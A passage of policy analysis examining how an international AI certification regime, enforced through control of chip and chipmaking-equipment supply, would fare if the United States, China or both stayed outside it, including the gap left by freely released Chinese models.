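The plan works on Malaysia because Malaysia needs the members' chips more than the members need Malaysia's trade. The United States is in the opposite position. If it refused certification, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to stop supplying their largest customers and risk the American response. The Dutch machines contain American parts, so Washington could cut off the factories itself. The EU would have to turn away goods from a country that sells it more than 300 billion euros' worth a year, many of them made with the help of American AI. A government could reasonably refuse to take these risks.

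The members would be more likely to grant the United States an exemption or certify it on weak evidence. Either would be worse than no certificate, because Malaysia would have to meet a standard that the country with the strongest models did not.

If China stayed out and the United States joined, part of the plan could still work. The countries that supply the best chips and chipmaking machines would all be members, and several of them already restrict sales to China. But China has faced those restrictions since 2022 and has built up its own chip industry, so the threat of losing access has less force than it would against a country new to it. China also exported more than $3.5 trillion of goods in 2024, so members would be very unlikely to ban phones and cars because a Chinese factory had used a Chinese model.

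Chinese developers also give away many of their models. A company in Brazil could download one and use it to design a product, which would embody AI from an uncertified jurisdiction even though Brazil was certified. The members could forbid certified countries to use such models, which would be unpopular in places that cannot afford American ones. Or they could ignore the use of these models, which would leave a large gap in the standard.

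With both countries outside, the remaining members would have many customers but few of the leading developers. They could still require companies to meet the standard before selling AI services to their citizens, as the EU does under its AI Act. That rule would apply to a developer in California regardless of the US government's view of certification. But without a trustworthy US certificate, the members would have to examine the company's models themselves. They would need a laboratory to do this, which certifying states was meant to make unnecessary.
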